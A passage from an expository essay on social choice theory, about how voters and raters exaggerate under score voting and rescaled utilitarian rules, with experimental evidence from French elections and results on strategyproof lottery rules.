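Whoever draws up the list of options can exploit this. In Menton's example, a loses if c is not running, so a's supporters could win by persuading c to stand. Menton's main results concern how hard such schemes are to plan. Under plain range voting, nobody can make a losing candidate win by adding other candidates. Under the rescaled version it is possible, but Menton proves that deciding whether it would work is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. That difficulty offers little protection when there are only a few options, because an organizer can try every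 combination.

### The options in between

Mr. Jones can still get his evening of bridge under rescaling. With the movies on the list, he can score music at 0 instead of 0.75. Music's total then falls from 3.25 to 2.5, and bridge wins with 3. His ballot of 1, 0 and 0 already uses the full range, so rescaling doesn't change it.

The direction in which it pays to move a middle option depends on the other ballots. Take a rater whose true utilities for X, Y and Z are 1, 0.6 and 0, and suppose that three other people have already submitted their rescaled scores:

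| | X | Y | Z | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Y is close to X** | | | | |
| Total from the others | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.0 | |
| If she reports 1, 0.6, 0 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 1.0 | Y |
| If she reports 1, 0, 0 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.0 | X |
| **Y is close to Z** | | | | |
| Total from the others | 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.7 | |
| If she reports 1, 0.6, 0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.7 | Z |
| If she reports 1, 1, 0 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 2.7 | Y |

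If Y could beat her favourite, she gains 0.4 by pretending to dislike Y as much as Z. If only Y can beat Z, she gains 0.6 by pretending to like Y as much as X.

Her two gaps, from X to Y and from Y to Z, always add up to 1 after rescaling, so she can widen one only by narrowing the other. Either way, she gains influence over one contest and loses influence over the other. She loses little, though, if the contest with the narrower gap is unlikely to be close. Carol and Dan faced no such tradeoff, because each could widen the only gap that mattered without limit.

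### How large groups push middle scores to the ends

In practice she has to choose her score for Y, $y$, without knowing the other totals. She gives X a 1 and Z a 0, as before. Suppose the group is large. Let $p_{XY}$ be the chance that X and Y are close enough at the top that a one-point gap in her scores would decide between them, and define $p_{YZ}$ and $p_{XZ}$ in the same way.

In a large group, any exact lead of one option over another is about as likely as a slightly larger or smaller lead. A gap of half a point is therefore half as likely to be decisive as a gap of one point. Her gap between X and Y is $1 - y$, and if it is decisive she gains 0.4, because she gets X instead of Y. Her gap between Y and Z is $y$, and if it is decisive she gains 0.6. The gap between X and Z is always 1 and would gain her the full point. Compared with staying at home, her expected gain is

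$$G(y) = 0.4\,p_{XY}\,(1 - y) + 0.6\,p_{YZ}\,y + p_{XZ}$$

On a graph this is a straight line in $y$, with slope

$$0.6\,p_{YZ} - 0.4\,p_{XY}$$

A straight line is highest at one of its ends. If $p_{YZ}(0.6)$ is greater than $p_{XY}(0.4)$, she should give Y a 1, and if it is smaller, she should give Y a 0. Her honest score of 0.6 is a best answer only if the two are equal, and then every score is equally good.

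Suppose, for instance, that a decisive contest between X and Y has a chance of 1 in 1,000 and one between Y and Z a chance of 1 in 2,000. The first term is then 0.0003 and the second 0.0004, so she should score Y at 0. A rater who values Y at 0.7 instead of 0.6 gets 0.00035 and 0.0003, and should score it at 1. In general, someone whose true utility for Y is $u$ should score it at 1 when

$$u > \frac{p_{XY}}{p_{XY} + p_{YZ}}$$

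With these chances, the cutoff is two thirds. A rater who values Y at 0.01 and one who values it at 0.66 would hand in the same ballot, so a ballot shows only whether the strength of a rater's preference is above or below the cutoff.

The same reasoning works for any number of options. For each option $k$, the rater adds up

$$\sum_{j \neq k} p_{kj}\,(u_k - u_j)$$

over all the other options $j$. She scores $k$ at the top of the scale if the sum is positive and at the bottom if it is negative. The sum can't be negative for her favourite or positive for her least-liked option, so her best ballot will use both ends of the scale even if nobody rescales it. In a large group of strategic raters, range normalization has nothing left to do.

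### Score ballots become approval ballots

A ballot with only top and bottom scores is an approval ballot. Under *approval voting*, each voter approves as many candidates as she likes, and the candidate with the most approvals wins. Dhillon and Mertens foresaw that their rule would tend to produce such ballots. They wrote that, except perhaps in very small groups, voters would find that only scores of 0 and 1 give their votes the most effect (quoted in Nuñez and Laslier, 2014, *Preference intensity representation*).

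Nuñez and Laslier turned this remark into a theorem about *additive* rules, under which each voter gives points to the candidates and the candidate with the most points wins. They call a ballot *extremal* if it distinguishes between at least two candidates and is not a mixture of other permitted ballots. On a scale from 0 to 2, the ballot (2, 1, 0) is not extremal, because it is an equal mixture of (2, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 0). Both of those are extremal, and a voter who casts either one expresses an opinion as strongly as the scale allows.

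The proof relies on expected gain being linear in the scores. In a large election, a voter's expected gain from (2, 1, 0) is the average of her gains from (2, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 0). So if (2, 1, 0) is a best ballot for her, the other two must be equally good, since otherwise one of them would be better. If half of a large bloc of like-minded voters switched from (2, 1, 0) to (2, 2, 0) and the other half switched to (2, 0, 0), the expected totals would stay the same, the same contests would be close, and no other voter would have a reason to change her ballot. Hence for every equilibrium with moderate ballots there is an equivalent one, with the same likely winners, in which every ballot is extremal.

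It follows that two additive rules lead to the same equilibria if their extremal ballots are the same apart from the size of the unit. On a scale from 0 to $m$, the extremal ballots give every candidate either 0 or $m$, without giving all candidates the same score. Apart from the unit, these are the ballots of approval voting. A ballot with a hundred grades is therefore equivalent to one with two if voters are strategic and the electorate is large. *Utilitarian Approval Voting* (2026) proposes producing a similar ballot through the counting rule, which converts every rating above a threshold into an approval.

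The theorem shows that finer grades do not change who can win. It still allows ballots that are not extreme, since a voter exactly on the cutoff can give any middle score.

Laslier (2006), in *Strategic approval voting in a large electorate*, studied a large election in which each approval has a small chance of being lost in the count. Some close races are then far more likely than others, and any other candidate's most likely close race is against the expected winner. A strategic voter should therefore approve every candidate she prefers to the expected winner and nobody she likes less. She should approve the expected winner too if she prefers that candidate to the main rival.

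The rater who prefers X to Y and Y to Z should therefore approve Y if she expects Z to win, but not if she expects X to win. If she expects Y to win, she should approve it when Z is the main rival, but not when X is. Her utility of 0.6 for Y does not affect these decisions, and she would cast the same ballot if it were 0.01. Intensity still mattered a little in the pivot rule above because the two close contests were comparably likely. When one contest is overwhelmingly more likely than the other, the cutoff moves to 0 or 1 and only the order of her preferences counts.

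Such a ballot never places a candidate above one the voter likes better. Approval voting allows several ballots that are honest in this sense. Here the rater can approve X alone or both X and Y, and either choice fits her ranking. Laslier cites the political scientist Richard Niemi, who complained in 1984 that this choice "almost begs the voter to think and behave strategically". Niemi had a point, but the strategy misstates only how much the voter likes Y compared with the others, never which of two candidates she prefers. Laslier also proves that if some candidate would beat every other in a two-way majority vote, strategic approval voting elects that candidate. The result is a kind of majority decision, even though the ballot was meant to record degrees of support. Whether it is worse for total welfare than honest scores would have been depends on how the stakes are spread among voters.

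### A fixed total of points

*Cumulative voting*, which gives each rater a fixed number of points to divide among the options, might discourage exaggeration. A rater with ten points who wants to support X more strongly has to take points from Y or Z, so the system seems to force her to set priorities.

In a large group, cumulative voting forces a strategic voter to put all her points on one option. Each extra point on an option is worth as much to her as the one before, so the best use of her first point is also the best use of the other nine. In Nuñez and Laslier's terms, the only extremal ballots are those that put every point on one candidate. With two points and three candidates, for example, the ballot (1, 1, 0) is not extremal because it lies halfway between (2, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0). They prove that cumulative voting is strategically equivalent to *plurality voting*, in which each voter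 names one candidate and the candidate with the most votes wins.

This brings back an incentive to abandon one's favourite, which score ballots avoid. Suppose a rater values X, Y and Z at 1, 0.6 and 0, but X is far behind and the contest is between Y and Z. Every point she gives X is one she can't use to help Y beat Z, so her best ballot gives all ten points to Y.

The winner may also depend heavily on what voters expect. Nuñez and Laslier show that under cumulative voting, any candidate who would beat at least one other in a majority vote can win in some equilibrium. If all voters expect these two to be the front-runners, they each put all their points on whichever of the two they prefer. The two then become the front-runners, no matter how popular the other candidates are.

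Allowing new kinds of ballot changes a rule's equilibria only if some of the new ballots are extremal. Letting voters fully support several candidates adds extremal ballots, but lengthening the scale alone does not. A rule that permits any score up to the maximum for every candidate gives voters as much freedom as an additive rule with that maximum can, and in a large election it is equivalent to approval voting.

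### Why small groups are different

The argument for extreme scores holds only if one rater's ballot has no noticeable effect on which contests are close. This condition fails in a committee, because the first point a member gives an option can have a quite different effect from the second.

Nuñez and Laslier construct an example with seven voters, three candidates and scores from 0 to 2. Three voters give A 2 points and the others nothing. One voter gives 2 points to C alone. Another also gives C 2 points, but is equally likely to give B 0, 1 or 2. The remaining two voters value A, B and C at 0, 6 and 1, so they strongly prefer B and slightly prefer C to A. Suppose one of these two gives B 2 points and C 1. The other will certainly give B 2 points too, but must decide how many to give C.

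Apart from her own score for C, the totals are 6 for A, 5 for C, and 4, 5 or 6 for B, depending on the unpredictable voter. If ties are settled at random, her expected utilities are:

| Her score for C | What happens | Her expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A wins, or A and B tie if B reaches 6 | 1 |
| 1 | A and C tie, or all three tie if B reaches 6 | 1.11 |
| 2 | C always wins | 1 |

Giving C 0 points usually leaves A in front, while giving C 2 points makes C win outright and leaves B no chance. The middle score is her only best choice because it helps C catch up with A while still allowing B to win. Nuñez and Laslier show that this equilibrium survives even if every voter may occasionally cast the wrong ballot.

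The example shows that strategic raters in small groups don't always use the ends of the scale, but her middle score still overstates her liking for C. Her true utility for C is one sixth of the way from A to B. On a scale from 0 to 2 that is a third of a point, so the nearest available score is 0. By giving C a 1, she makes it look half as good as B. *Overstating*, an earlier version of the paper, adds that even in small electorates a finer scale does not greatly change the set of possible winners.

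When the other raters' totals for X, Y and Z are 0.5, 1.9 and 2.7, any score for Y above 0.8 makes Y win, so a rater who knows the totals doesn't need to give Y a 1. The extreme score is useful mainly when she is unsure how high a score Y needs.

### Dividing goods

Misreporting under relative utilitarianism can have a much more orderly result when raters divide goods among themselves instead of choosing one option for everybody, as they have so far. Sobel (2001), in *Manipulation of preferences and relative utilitarianism*, studied a game in which each person reports a utility function for bundles of goods, and the goods are then split to maximize the sum of the rescaled reports. People may lie, but their reported functions must be increasing (more is better) and concave (each extra unit adds no more than the one before).

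Suppose Ann and Bob are dividing a cake. Rescaling fixes each person's value for no cake at 0 and for the whole cake at 1, but they can still cheat by misreporting how much they value the shares in between. Bob reports honestly that he enjoys every slice equally. Ann claims that 90% of the cake would make her as happy as all of it. Each slice up to 90% then adds slightly more to her reported utility than it takes from Bob's, so the rule gives her 90%. Bob can reply that 85% would make him as happy as the whole cake. His reported utility now rises faster per slice than Ann's, so he gets 85% and she gets the rest. Ann can reply with 80%, and so on.

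Unlike Carol and Dan's bidding, this comes to an end. Once Ann claims to be content with half, each percent of the cake in her half is worth a fiftieth of a point. To take any of it, Bob would have to claim that each percent beyond his own first half is worth at least as much to him. But his reported slices can't grow in value, so his first half would then have to be worth at least a full point, which leaves nothing for the slices beyond it. So neither can get more than half, and they share the cake equally.

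Sobel's theorem covers any number of people and goods. Suppose everyone receives the same amount of play money, and nobody may plan to buy more of a good than exists. Someone then sets prices so that when everyone buys the bundle they like best, their purchases add up exactly to what is available. Economists call the result a constrained equal-income competitive equilibrium. Sobel proves that every such division, based on people's true utilities, is a Nash equilibrium outcome of the misreporting game, and gives conditions under which these are the only equilibrium outcomes if people don't randomize their reports. If two people divide a single cake, each buys half. With wine and bread, Ann may spend all her money on wine and Bob all of his on bread, if those are their real tastes.

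This is a far better outcome than a bidding war. Because everyone has the same budget, anyone could have bought another person's bundle, so nobody envies anybody else. Nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off, either. But the lies make it impossible to compare people's utilities. Suppose a quarter of the cake gives Ann a true utility of 0.9, with the remaining 0.1 spread evenly over the rest, while Bob enjoys every slice equally. With honest reports, relative utilitarianism would give Ann a quarter and Bob three quarters, for a total utility of 1.65, compared with about 1.43 for the equal split.

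Twenty years earlier, Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, had found a similar pattern for two people. The equal-income divisions are also equilibrium outcomes under a class of bargaining rules that includes the Nash solution, which maximizes the product of the two people's gains. The lies that lead to equal shares can be quite different. According to Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, two people who divide a single good by the Nash solution do best to claim that they enjoy every unit equally, and they end up with equal shares, as Ann and Bob did by claiming that they would soon have enough.

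Much depends on the requirement that reports be concave. If Ann could claim that anything less than nine tenths of the cake was worthless to her, while Bob claimed to be content with half, she would get nine tenths, because that division would produce a reported total of 1.2, compared with 1 for an equal split. Gómez studied the Nash solution without this requirement and found many equilibria instead of one, and an advantage for whoever can commit to a claim first. An arbitrator can refuse claims like Ann's, but Gómez sees no reason why people willing to lie about their preferences would limit themselves to concave lies when they bargain without one.

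## How often people exaggerate, and what it costs

If voters in a large election cared only about the result, almost every score that mattered would be at the top or bottom of the scale. French researchers tested this during the 2012 and 2017 presidential elections by inviting people to fill in experimental ballots just after they cast their official votes.

### French voters with score ballots

*How voters use grade scales in evaluative voting* (Baujard, Gavrel and colleagues, 2017) describes the results of a 2012 study at five polling stations, in which 2,340 of the 4,319 invited voters took part. Each participant filled in an approval ballot and a score ballot for the ten candidates. Scores ran from 0 to 2 in Saint-Étienne, from -1 to 1 in Louvigny, and in Strasbourg from 0 to 20, the usual scale in French schools.

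On the 0–20 scale, 42% of all scores were 0, counting candidates left blank, but only 3% were 20. More than half were in between, many at 5, 10 and 15. With ten candidates per ballot, 3% is about 0.3 top scores per voter, so at least seven in ten voters gave nobody a 20.

In 2017, the researchers assigned the scales at random within each polling station, which makes the comparison between scales more reliable. Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon (2020), in *Some regrettable grading scale effects under different versions of evaluative voting*, report on 661 voters in Hérouville-Saint-Clair, in Normandy, who scored eleven candidates on one of two scales:

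| | Scale from 0 to 3 | Scale from 0 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ballots with only end scores | 11.7% | 4.5% |
| The same, counting only the five major candidates | 18% | 8.7% |
| Ballots that used both ends of the scale | 83.5% | 65.0% |

The second row is the fairer test of strategy, because a strategic voter has no reason to care what score she gives a candidate who can't win. Part of the fall from left to right occurs because the longer scale has more scores between its ends. Someone who picked scores at random would choose the top or bottom score half the time on the shorter scale and a third of the time on the longer one.

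The last row is harder to reconcile with strategic voting. Nearly all voters gave somebody the lowest score, so those who did not use the full range gave nobody the highest. On the longer scale, 35% of voters did this, even though giving a favourite the top score can help a voter and never hurts.

These voters also had less influence. Someone who uses only the scores from 0 to 3 on the 0-to-5 scale can add at most three fifths as much to a candidate's lead as someone who uses the whole scale. Baujard and colleagues object that this gives otherwise equal voters unequal weight. Sylvain Spinelli, who heads a French association that campaigns for score voting, told an interviewer that such voters are in effect "abstaining just a bit". Range normalization would restore their full influence, even to those who had meant to give some of it up.

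The ballots had no effect on who became president, so there was little reason to vote strategically. Baujard and colleagues expect that strategic voting would increase if France adopted such a rule, because parties and the media would discuss how to use it. The figures come from volunteers filling in an unfamiliar score ballot when no one was campaigning for their points. The share of extreme ballots in a real election could be much higher.

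Changing the labels on the scale had a surprisingly large effect. A voter who treats scores purely as a means of influence should use -1, 0 and 1 just as she would use 0, 1 and 2. In 2012, however, the average score was 0.56 on the scale from 0 to 2 and 0.82 on the scale from -1 to 1, after adding 1 to the latter to make them comparable. Blanks account for part of the difference because they counted as 0, the lowest score on the first scale but the middle score on the second.

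In 2017, blanks always counted as the lowest score, but the label on that score still had an effect. Among 1,016 participants in Strasbourg, the average for Jacques Cheminade, a little-known candidate, rose from 0.14 to 0.37 on three-point scales when the lowest score was labelled -1 instead of 0. The average for the far-right leader Marine Le Pen rose only from 0.15 to 0.18. Many voters who were willing to give Cheminade a 0 as the lowest score seem to have been reluctant to give him a -1.

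### Three reasons for an extreme score

A rater who gives only 0s and 5s may be exaggerating, but she may instead have strong opinions or a habit of choosing the ends of any scale, which survey researchers call *extreme response style*. Counting extreme scores can therefore overstate how common exaggeration is. It can also understate how common exaggeration is, because it misses a rater who raises a score from 6 to 8 on a ten-point scale.

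Comparing scores for different candidates helps to separate these causes. On the 0–5 scale in Hérouville, only 7% of the voters who did not approve of Le Pen gave her a middle score, while 45% of those who did not approve of Emmanuel Macron gave him one. Strategic voters would have given both candidates extreme scores because both were serious contenders, and voters with an extreme response style would have done the same regardless. Strong dislike of Le Pen better explains the difference, although the two groups of voters were not identical.

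A more decisive test changes only the incentive to exaggerate. A researcher could tell a random half of the raters that the average of their reports will decide the outcome, and the other half that the median, the middle report when all are put in order, will decide it. The two halves should have similar opinions and habits, so if reports are more extreme under the average, the rule is the likely cause. Telling half of the raters that their scores will not count would work similarly. Hillinger's proposal to ask voters for both their sincere scores and their actual ballots is simpler, but it relies on people admitting that the two differ.

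Experimenters can assign preferences by paying each participant according to the group's decision. They then know what she wants and can measure how far her report departs from it.

### When experimenters know the true preferences

In most of these experiments, people state a position instead of scoring each option. Colleagues who share an office might, for example, set the thermostat to the average of their requests. Suppose one of five colleagues wants 22 degrees and the other four requests average 20. An honest request would set the thermostat to 20.4, but she can get 22 by asking for 30. She is exaggerating her ideal temperature instead of the gap between two options, but for the same reason, to pull an average towards what she wants. The statistician Francis Galton complained in 1907 that averaging gives power "to cranks in proportion to their crankiness".

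Louis, Núñez and Xefteris (2019), in *Trimming Extreme Opinions in Preference Aggregation*, had groups of five make such decisions under three rules. The first averaged all five reports, the second dropped the highest and lowest before averaging, and the third took the median. Participants misreported to broadly the same extent under the first two rules. They reported more honestly under the median, where misreporting no longer helps. The experimenters had assigned the preferences, so strong opinions can't explain the change, and a habit of giving extreme answers should have appeared under all three rules.

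Dropping the highest and lowest reports doesn't remove the incentive to exaggerate, because an extreme report changes which of the others count. Suppose four judges give a performance 5.0, 5.2, 5.4 and 5.6, and the fifth thinks it deserves 5.3. If she gives 5.3, the average without the highest and lowest scores is 5.3. If she gives 6.0 instead, her own score is dropped, but the 5.6 now counts and the average rises to 5.4.

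People exaggerate less reliably when it is hard to work out how. Puppe and Rollmann (2021), in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, asked groups of five to divide a budget among three projects. When the average of the proposals decided the budget, participants made extreme proposals if the best strategy was easy to see, but they played the best strategy less often when it was harder to see. They were honest more often under a rule based on medians, though still not usually. In two of the four sets of preferences, one participant could have obtained exactly her ideal budget under the median-based rule by misreporting in the right way, provided that the others were honest, but nobody managed to do so.

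*Strategic, Sincere, and Heuristic Voting under Four Election Rules* describes a similar pattern in laboratory elections. Strategic calculation predicted people's votes very well in single-round elections and under approval voting, but poorly in two-round elections, where the calculations are harder. In those elections, people used simple rules of thumb or voted sincerely. Giving an option the highest or lowest possible score is among the easiest strategies, so laboratory participants should find it more readily than most other strategies.

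In *Individual Behavior under Evaluative Voting*, the French team compared the 2012 field experiment with a laboratory version in which money determined people's preferences. Laboratory participants used the different scales in similar ways, but real voters did not. The researchers suggest that a negative score may mean something different when given to a real politician. People who would exaggerate about an abstract option for money might therefore behave differently when judging something they care about.

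### Judges with a country to support

Figure skating judges score athletes from their own countries, and their scores decide who wins medals. A judge who favours a compatriot may be acting strategically, or she may sincerely prefer the style of skating she grew up with. *Nationalism in Winter Sports Judging* (2006), a study of figure skating and ski jumping by the economist Eric Zitzewitz, found that judges gave athletes from their own country higher scores than the other judges on the panel did. The size of this bias varied with the stakes, how closely others were watching, and how subjective the judgment was. A sincere difference in taste would not explain this variation well.

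Judges in the two sports reacted differently to one another's bias. In ski jumping, the rest of the panel tended to compensate for a biased colleague by giving that colleague's compatriot lower marks. In figure skating, Zitzewitz found signs that judges traded votes and formed blocs. Panels of experts can therefore limit the effect of exaggeration or coordinate it, so it is hard to tell how a biased score affected the final result without knowing how the other judges responded.

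None of these experiments involved people rating AI answers, so the rates of exaggeration they found may not apply to those ratings. An annotator paid by the hour may not care which of two answers wins, while a user who wants a chatbot to share her politics has a stake much like a partisan voter's. Researchers could test both groups with the same designs, for example by telling a random half of each group that their ratings will shape the next model.

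### When strategic voting helps

The philosopher Aki Lehtinen argues that strategic voting usually benefits voters as a group. In *The welfare consequences of strategic behaviour under approval and plurality voting* (2008), he simulated elections with three candidates and 2,001 voters. Each voter received a noisy signal of the candidates' support, much like an opinion poll, and chose the ballot with the highest expected utility. Lehtinen then counted how often the candidate with the highest total utility won.

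Ianovski, Teplova and Kuka (2022), in *Welfare effects of strategic voting under scoring rules*, report that strategic voting raised this share from about 35% to as much as 95% under plurality voting. Under approval voting, the share was high whether or not voters were strategic.

The reason is that voters with different intensities respond differently to the same poll. Suppose a voter's favourite is trailing, and she values her favourite at 1, her second choice at $u$ and her last choice at 0. One vote has 10 chances in a million of deciding between the second and last choices, and 2 in a million of deciding between her favourite and either of the others. If she switches her vote from her favourite to her second choice, her expected gain in millionths of a point is

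$$10u - 2 - 2 \cdot 2(1-u) = 14u - 6$$

The first term is the gain from helping her second choice beat her last choice. The second term is the loss from no longer helping her favourite beat her last choice. The third term counts double because switching takes a vote from her favourite and gives it to a direct rival.

If she values her second choice at 0.9, she gains 6.6 millionths by switching. If she values it at 0.1, she would lose 4.6 millionths and should stay with her favourite. Across a large electorate, a candidate who is many people's well-liked second choice therefore picks up more strategic votes than one they barely prefer to the worst candidate. Strategic voting thus adds information about second choices, which a sincere plurality ballot leaves out.

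Lehtinen's argument does not apply directly when scores are added up. If everyone gives sincere scores on a common scale, the option with the highest total utility always wins, so strategic voting can't improve the result and may make it worse. Lehtinen (2015) acknowledges this in *A welfarist critique of social choice theory*, but notes that range voting is so easy to manipulate that very few theorists trust this guarantee to hold in practice.

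Lehtinen's results for approval voting still give a rough idea of how much harm exaggeration would do. In a large electorate, strategic voters with score ballots in effect cast approval ballots, and Lehtinen found that strategic approval voting often chose the best candidate in close to 100% of elections. So if everyone exaggerates, it may do fairly little harm when there are three candidates and voters are unsure who will win.

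That estimate depends on several favourable assumptions. When Lehtinen's voters were unrealistically confident in their polls, many of them approved only their favourite, and approval voting did little better than sincere plurality voting. He also limited how much one person's stakes could exceed another's, arguing that no voter should count a hundred times as much as another. Voters can use approval ballots to show that they like their second choice nearly as much as their first, but not that they have more at stake than their neighbours. With only two options, there is no second choice to approve, so strategic voting becomes a simple majority vote. At the dinner party, the guests would then lose 5 of the 24 points of utility they could have had.

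### When it does harm

Ianovski and colleagues also simulated strategic voting, but found that it nearly always lowered welfare. They tested 15 rules that give points for rank, most often with ten voters and anywhere from 3 to 100 candidates. A single voter knew how everyone else would vote and cast the ballot that served her best, while the rest were sincere. The two sets of simulations differ in almost every assumption:

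| | Lehtinen | Ianovski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who votes strategically | Everybody | One voter |
| What strategic voters know | A noisy signal of each candidate's support | Everyone else's ballot |
| How welfare is measured | By total utility | By the winner's place in voters' rankings |

The estimated effect of strategic voting on welfare depends heavily on how welfare is measured. Ianovski and colleagues use several measures, including the number of Borda points the winner would get from sincere rankings. When everybody is honest, the Borda count maximizes this number by definition, so a strategic vote can only reduce it. The same is true of sincere score totals. Because the Borda measure is based on ranks, it also can't capture any benefit from expressing intensity. Lehtinen's earlier work instead measured total utility, which sincere rankings don't fully reveal, and found that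 strategic voting improved results under the Borda count.

The effect of strategic voting also depends on how many people do it. When everyone votes strategically, one group's tactics can offset another's, but nobody offsets the tactics of a lone strategist. Ianovski and colleagues describe a study by Chen and Yang of American-style open primaries, in which supporters of one party can help choose the other party's candidate. The result was worst when only these outsiders voted strategically, because they could give the other party an extreme candidate. It was best when everyone did, because the party's own supporters responded by backing someone more moderate.

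The two studies agree about plurality voting, since it also tended to produce better results with a strategic voter in the simulations of Ianovski and colleagues. Strategic voting helps most under rules that ignore much of the information sincere voters could provide, and mainly does harm under rules that already use the relevant information.

For a small panel, one well-informed strategist is a reasonable assumption. As Ianovski and colleagues point out, a member of a hiring committee can learn how her colleagues plan to rank the candidates by asking them over coffee. They also ran simulations based on real judges' rankings from a skating event with a clear best skater but unusual disagreement among the judges. Under the Borda count, one strategic judge could sometimes change the winner on panels of up to about 50 members. Under rules that punish a last place very heavily, one judge could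 do so even on a panel of 100. These simulations show how much harm a dishonest judge could do, but they don't measure how often real judges try.

Manipulation can succeed often and still do only modest damage. Lu and colleagues used data from an election in Dublin West to simulate groups of manipulators under the Borda count. The groups could often change the winner, but the loss to sincere voters never exceeded 5%, because a group is most likely to succeed with a candidate who is already popular.

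Some evidence of harm also comes from real people. Puppe and Rollmann chose their participants' preferences so that the most obvious equilibrium would give the same budget under the average-based and median-based rules, but participants' average welfare was significantly higher under the median-based rule. They warn that under the average-based rule, people can misjudge their best strategy and end up with a budget that leaves some worse off without helping anyone.

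The French ballots suggest that some voters use the full scale and many others do not, a situation that neither set of simulations covers well. Suppose 55 voters prefer X to Y by 3 points on a scale from 0 to 5, and 45 prefer Y to X by 3 points. If all are honest, X wins 165 to 135. If only Y's supporters exaggerate and report a gap of 5, Y wins 225 to 165, and total utility falls by 30 points. If X's supporters exaggerate too, X wins again, 275 to 225. Universal exaggeration does no harm in this example because every voter has the same amount at stake.

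## How much intensity a truthful rule can use

A designer could try to prevent exaggeration with a strategyproof rule, under which raters can never gain by misreporting their preferences. Such a rule can make very little use of the intensity raters report unless it can charge or pay them.

With two options, a strategyproof rule cannot use intensity at all. Mr. Jones would always report whichever gap between his ratings gave bridge the best chance, so the rule must treat all his possible gaps alike. For the same reason, it must ignore how much Mr. Smith would suffer from an evening of bridge.

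The argument also works for three or more options if the rule never uses chance. If the winner changed when a rater altered her intensities but not her ranking, she would report whichever intensities gave her the better winner. A strategyproof rule without chance can therefore use only rankings. The *Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem*, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite published separately in 1973 and 1975, shows that if at least three options can win and raters may have any preferences, the only such rule is dictatorship. Restricting the possible preferences can allow other strategyproof rules, such as taking the median when people choose a temperature.

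### Drawing a rater by lot

Choosing the dictator at random can make a dictatorship fairer. In a *random dictatorship*, the group draws one rater by lot and adopts her favourite option. Each rater has a fixed probability of being drawn, which need not be the same for everyone. Nobody can gain by lying, because a rater's ballot matters only if she is drawn, and then she gets the option she named.

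In an unpublished 1980 paper, Hylland proved that choosing by lottery mostly doesn't help a truthful rule use intensity, even though a rater's choices between gambles reveal how highly she values a compromise. Dutta, Peters and Sen (2005) give a simpler proof in *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes*. Their version covers rules that take each rater's utilities, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and return a lottery over at least three options. They also require *unanimity*, meaning that an option everyone likes best must win for certain. The only strategyproof rules that satisfy unanimity are random dictatorships, which use only each rater's favourite.

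Dutta and colleagues show how much utility a random dictatorship can lose, using an example with 1,000 raters and 1,001 options. Each rater has a different favourite, but they all share the same second choice. A random dictatorship never selects that option because it always picks one rater's favourite. If everyone values the shared second choice at 0.9 and the options below it at almost nothing, selecting it would give a total utility of 900, while a random dictatorship always gives about 1.

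### Why the compromise gets no chance

The proof starts with two raters, the first of whom favours X and the second Y. Suppose the second rater likes X almost as much as Y. She can guarantee that X wins by naming it as her favourite, since the raters would then be unanimous. Rating honestly must give her a nearly as good result, so the rule has to put almost all of the probability on X and Y.

The split between X and Y can't depend on how the first rater scores the other options, or she would always use the scores that gave X the larger share. Similar arguments show that the split is the same for every pair of favourites and doesn't depend on which rater is nearly indifferent. Let $\lambda$ be the share of the first rater's favourite, which leaves $1-\lambda$ for the second rater's.

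The remaining step is to rule out a compromise, Z. With three options, suppose that both raters place Z just below their favourites, and that X, Y and Z then win with probabilities $x$, $y$ and $z$. Now imagine that the first rater's real favourite is Z, with X just behind and Y last. If she is honest, Z wins with probability $\lambda$ and Y wins otherwise. If she pretends to like X slightly better than Z, one of those two wins with probability $x+z$, and she is almost equally happy with either. Honesty is her best policy only if $\lambda \ge x+z$. The same argument for the second rater gives $1-\lambda \ge y+z$. Adding the two conditions gives

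$$1 \ge x+y+2z = 1+z,$$

so $z$ must be 0. Under a strategyproof rule, an option's chance never falls when a rater's utility for it rises. If Z has no chance when both raters like it almost as much as their favourites, it has none when they like it less.

Dutta and colleagues extend the result to larger groups by adding raters one at a time and treating two of the raters as a single person who casts two identical ballots.

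### Utilities that come in steps

The proof relies on raters who like two options almost equally. Dutta and colleagues therefore ask what happens if people can't perceive very small differences, so that their utilities come in steps of a fixed size.

Suppose two raters' utilities for three options are always multiples of one quarter. If the raters share a favourite, it wins. Otherwise each favourite wins half the time, unless the two rankings are exact opposites and both raters value the middle option at one half or more. In that case, the middle option wins 20% of the time and each favourite wins 40% of the time. This leaves neither rater worse off, because the middle option replaces equal chances of her best and worst options, which are worth one half to her on average.

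The danger is that someone will disguise her favourite as a compromise. Suppose the other rater ranks the options Y, Z, X and values Z at one half or more. A rater who values Z at 1, X at 0.75 and Y at 0 gets an average of 0.5 from honesty, because Z and Y each win half the time. If she claims to prefer X to Z, Z becomes the middle option, and she gets

$$0.2 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0.75 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.5.$$

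She gains nothing from the lie. But if utilities came in steps of 1/16, she might value X at 15/16 and would then gain from the same lie. To prevent that, the rule would have to cut the compromise's chance to 1/17, or about 6%. In general, with steps of size $\eta$, this rule can give the compromise a chance of at most $\eta/(1+\eta)$. Dutta and colleagues prove that as the steps shrink, any sequence of strategyproof rules that satisfy unanimity must approach a random dictatorship wherever it converges.

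Printing a ballot with only five scores would not be enough, because the steps have to exist in people's real utilities. A voter whose true value for X lies between two printed scores could still gain from misreporting.

### The quadratic lottery

A designer who gives up unanimity can use intensity without any such steps. Feige and Tennenholtz (2011), in *Responsive Lotteries*, designed lotteries that give a single person a reason to reveal her utilities. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen use one of them, the *quadratic lottery*, to make group decisions between three options. The rule draws a rater at random and looks at the value $\alpha$ that she reports for her second choice, on a scale where her favourite is 1 and her last choice is 0. It then picks an option with these probabilities:

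| | Formula | If $\alpha$ is close to 0 | If $\alpha$ is 0.5 | If $\alpha$ is close to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite | $(4-\alpha^2)/6$ | 67% | 62.5% | 50% |
| Second choice | $(1+2\alpha)/6$ | 17% | 33.3% | 50% |
| Last choice | $(1-\alpha)^2/6$ | 17% | 4.2% | 0% |

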